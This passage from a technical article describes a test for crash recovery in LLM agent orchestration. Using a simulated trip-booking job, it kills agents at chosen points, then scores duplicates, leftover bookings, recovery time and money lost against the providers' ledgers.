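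Other recent work leaves the same gap. *OrchestraBench* (2026) covers orchestration failures, but its recovery tests simulate those failures with prompts to a single Claude agent. Mraz and colleagues propose a handover to a fresh agent, but this still needs an orchestrator. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) describes an agent that discards failed steps and retries them. It reports higher data-analysis scores, which don't measure whether anyone undid a booking made with an outside service. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several recovery systems and finds that all of them still have to reconcile actions already released to outside services.

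### An interruption test with 15 runs

A company can fill this gap for its own jobs by removing the orchestrator on purpose. For the client visit, the test would work like this:

1. Build simulated versions of the hotel, the airline, the visa service, the car-hire firm and the mail server, with realistic fees and deadlines. Each keeps its own ledger, which the agents and the coordinator can't edit. A simulated clock lets 20:00 arrive within minutes.
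2. Choose one of the five steps and one of three stopping points: just before the request goes out, after the provider has acted but before the software records the receipt, or after it records the receipt.
3. Start the job. When it reaches that point, kill the orchestrator, the subagent and the process that sends their requests, and prevent all three from restarting.
4. Leave the recovery to whatever would be running in normal use, such as the coordinator, its timers and the alerts to the travel desk. Don't tell any of them about the crash.
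5. When the sales manager is asked about the trip, give a scripted answer that the client has called off the meeting.
6. Compare the providers' ledgers with the company's record and the final report.

Testing five steps with three stopping points each takes 15 runs. The first two stopping points are the most informative to compare, because both can leave the same log but only one leaves a booking. A coordinator can handle both correctly by checking with the provider, but if it guesses, it will get one wrong.

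The subagent must also stop in these runs, or it might save the receipt a moment later and invalidate the test at the second stopping point. The company should then repeat the 15 runs and kill only the orchestrator. The repeat runs show whether an orphaned subagent records the information it has and stops making new bookings.

The software should pause at a named point in the code while the tester kills it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against triggering the kill with a timer, because the test then covers whatever the program happened to be doing. It also recommends checking the process's exit status to confirm the kill. The provider's ledger shows whether the action had taken effect by the time of the kill.

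### What counts as a pass

The coordinator can't always avoid a loss, so the tester needs to know the smallest possible loss for each run. The table below gives this loss in euros for the original order of steps, assuming the hire car is free to cancel and the coordinator cancels everything in time.

| Step | Before the request | After the action, before the receipt | After the receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
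| 1. Hotel | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 2. Flight | 60 | 260 | 260 |
| 3. Visa fee | 260 | 340 | 340 |
| 4. Hire car | 340 | 340 | 340 |
| 5. Email | 340 | 340, and the client needs a correction | 340, and the client needs a correction |

The tester can then score each run on five measures.

| Measure | What to count | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | Extra bookings, payments, refunds or emails for the same planned step | None |
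| Missing effects | Actions or cancellations that the report lists as done but the provider's ledger doesn't show | None |
| Unrecorded residue | Bookings, charges or messages that remain but aren't in the final report | None |
| Time to settlement | Time from the crash until every step is settled or a named person has taken it over | By 17:00, while the travel desk can still act |
| Money lost | All charges minus refunds, including refunds that the provider has confirmed but not yet paid | No more than the smallest possible loss |

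Tests have to measure recovery time from the moment of the crash. Xu measured it from the moment recovery began and found median times of about one second or less. In the client visit example, the coordinator doesn't check the job until 15:00, so that measurement would miss most of the delay.

Passing a step to a person can be the right result, such as when the visa service has no way to look up a payment. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) similarly counts a safe decision not to act as correct when the task's rules require it. The tester should still count these cases separately, because a coordinator that refers every job to the travel desk would otherwise pass without recovering anything.

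The scores should come from the providers' ledgers rather than from the agent's own report or a search for repeated calls. When Trofimov and Novikov searched recorded agent runs for repeated calls, they found 75% of the duplications but only 41% of all the harm, because the search missed most deletions and wrong new actions.

The comparison can contain bugs. Trofimov and Novikov's software at first skipped large database tables, so it showed no changes to any shopping cart. They found the mistake by testing the software on cases with known changes. Before the 15 runs, a tester can likewise add a duplicate hotel booking to a ledger, delete a confirmed cancellation and leave a charge out of the report. If the scoring misses any of these errors, a pass is weak evidence that recovery worked.

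### Second crashes and repeated runs

The coordinator can crash too, so the company should also interrupt the recovery. For example, undoing the run that stops after the visa payment involves cancelling the hotel, withdrawing the visa application and cancelling the flight. Killing the coordinator at the same three stopping points for each of these steps adds nine runs, bringing the total to 24. The tester restarts the coordinator each time and applies the same pass criteria. A second refund or an unnecessary new booking would show that the coordinator doesn't continue properly from its own record.

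Next, the company should repeat the original 15 runs with the sales manager answering that the trip is still on. The coordinator then has to finish the missing steps, and the tester compares the cost with that of an uninterrupted trip. In a few runs, the sales manager shouldn't answer at all. The coordinator should then do only what someone approved in advance, such as cancelling the hotel at 19:00 and keeping the flight.

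Another test run should bring the old orchestrator back after the coordinator has claimed the job. The software should reject the old orchestrator's request for a hire car.

If ordinary code handles the whole recovery, a few repetitions of each run may be enough. A language model can act differently each time, so it needs many more. If a model passes the same run 20 times in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit below 5% takes about 60 consecutive passes. Simulated bookings make that many runs practical. The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, since RAC's group booking succeeded twice with Gemini 2.5 Flash but never with GPT-5.4.
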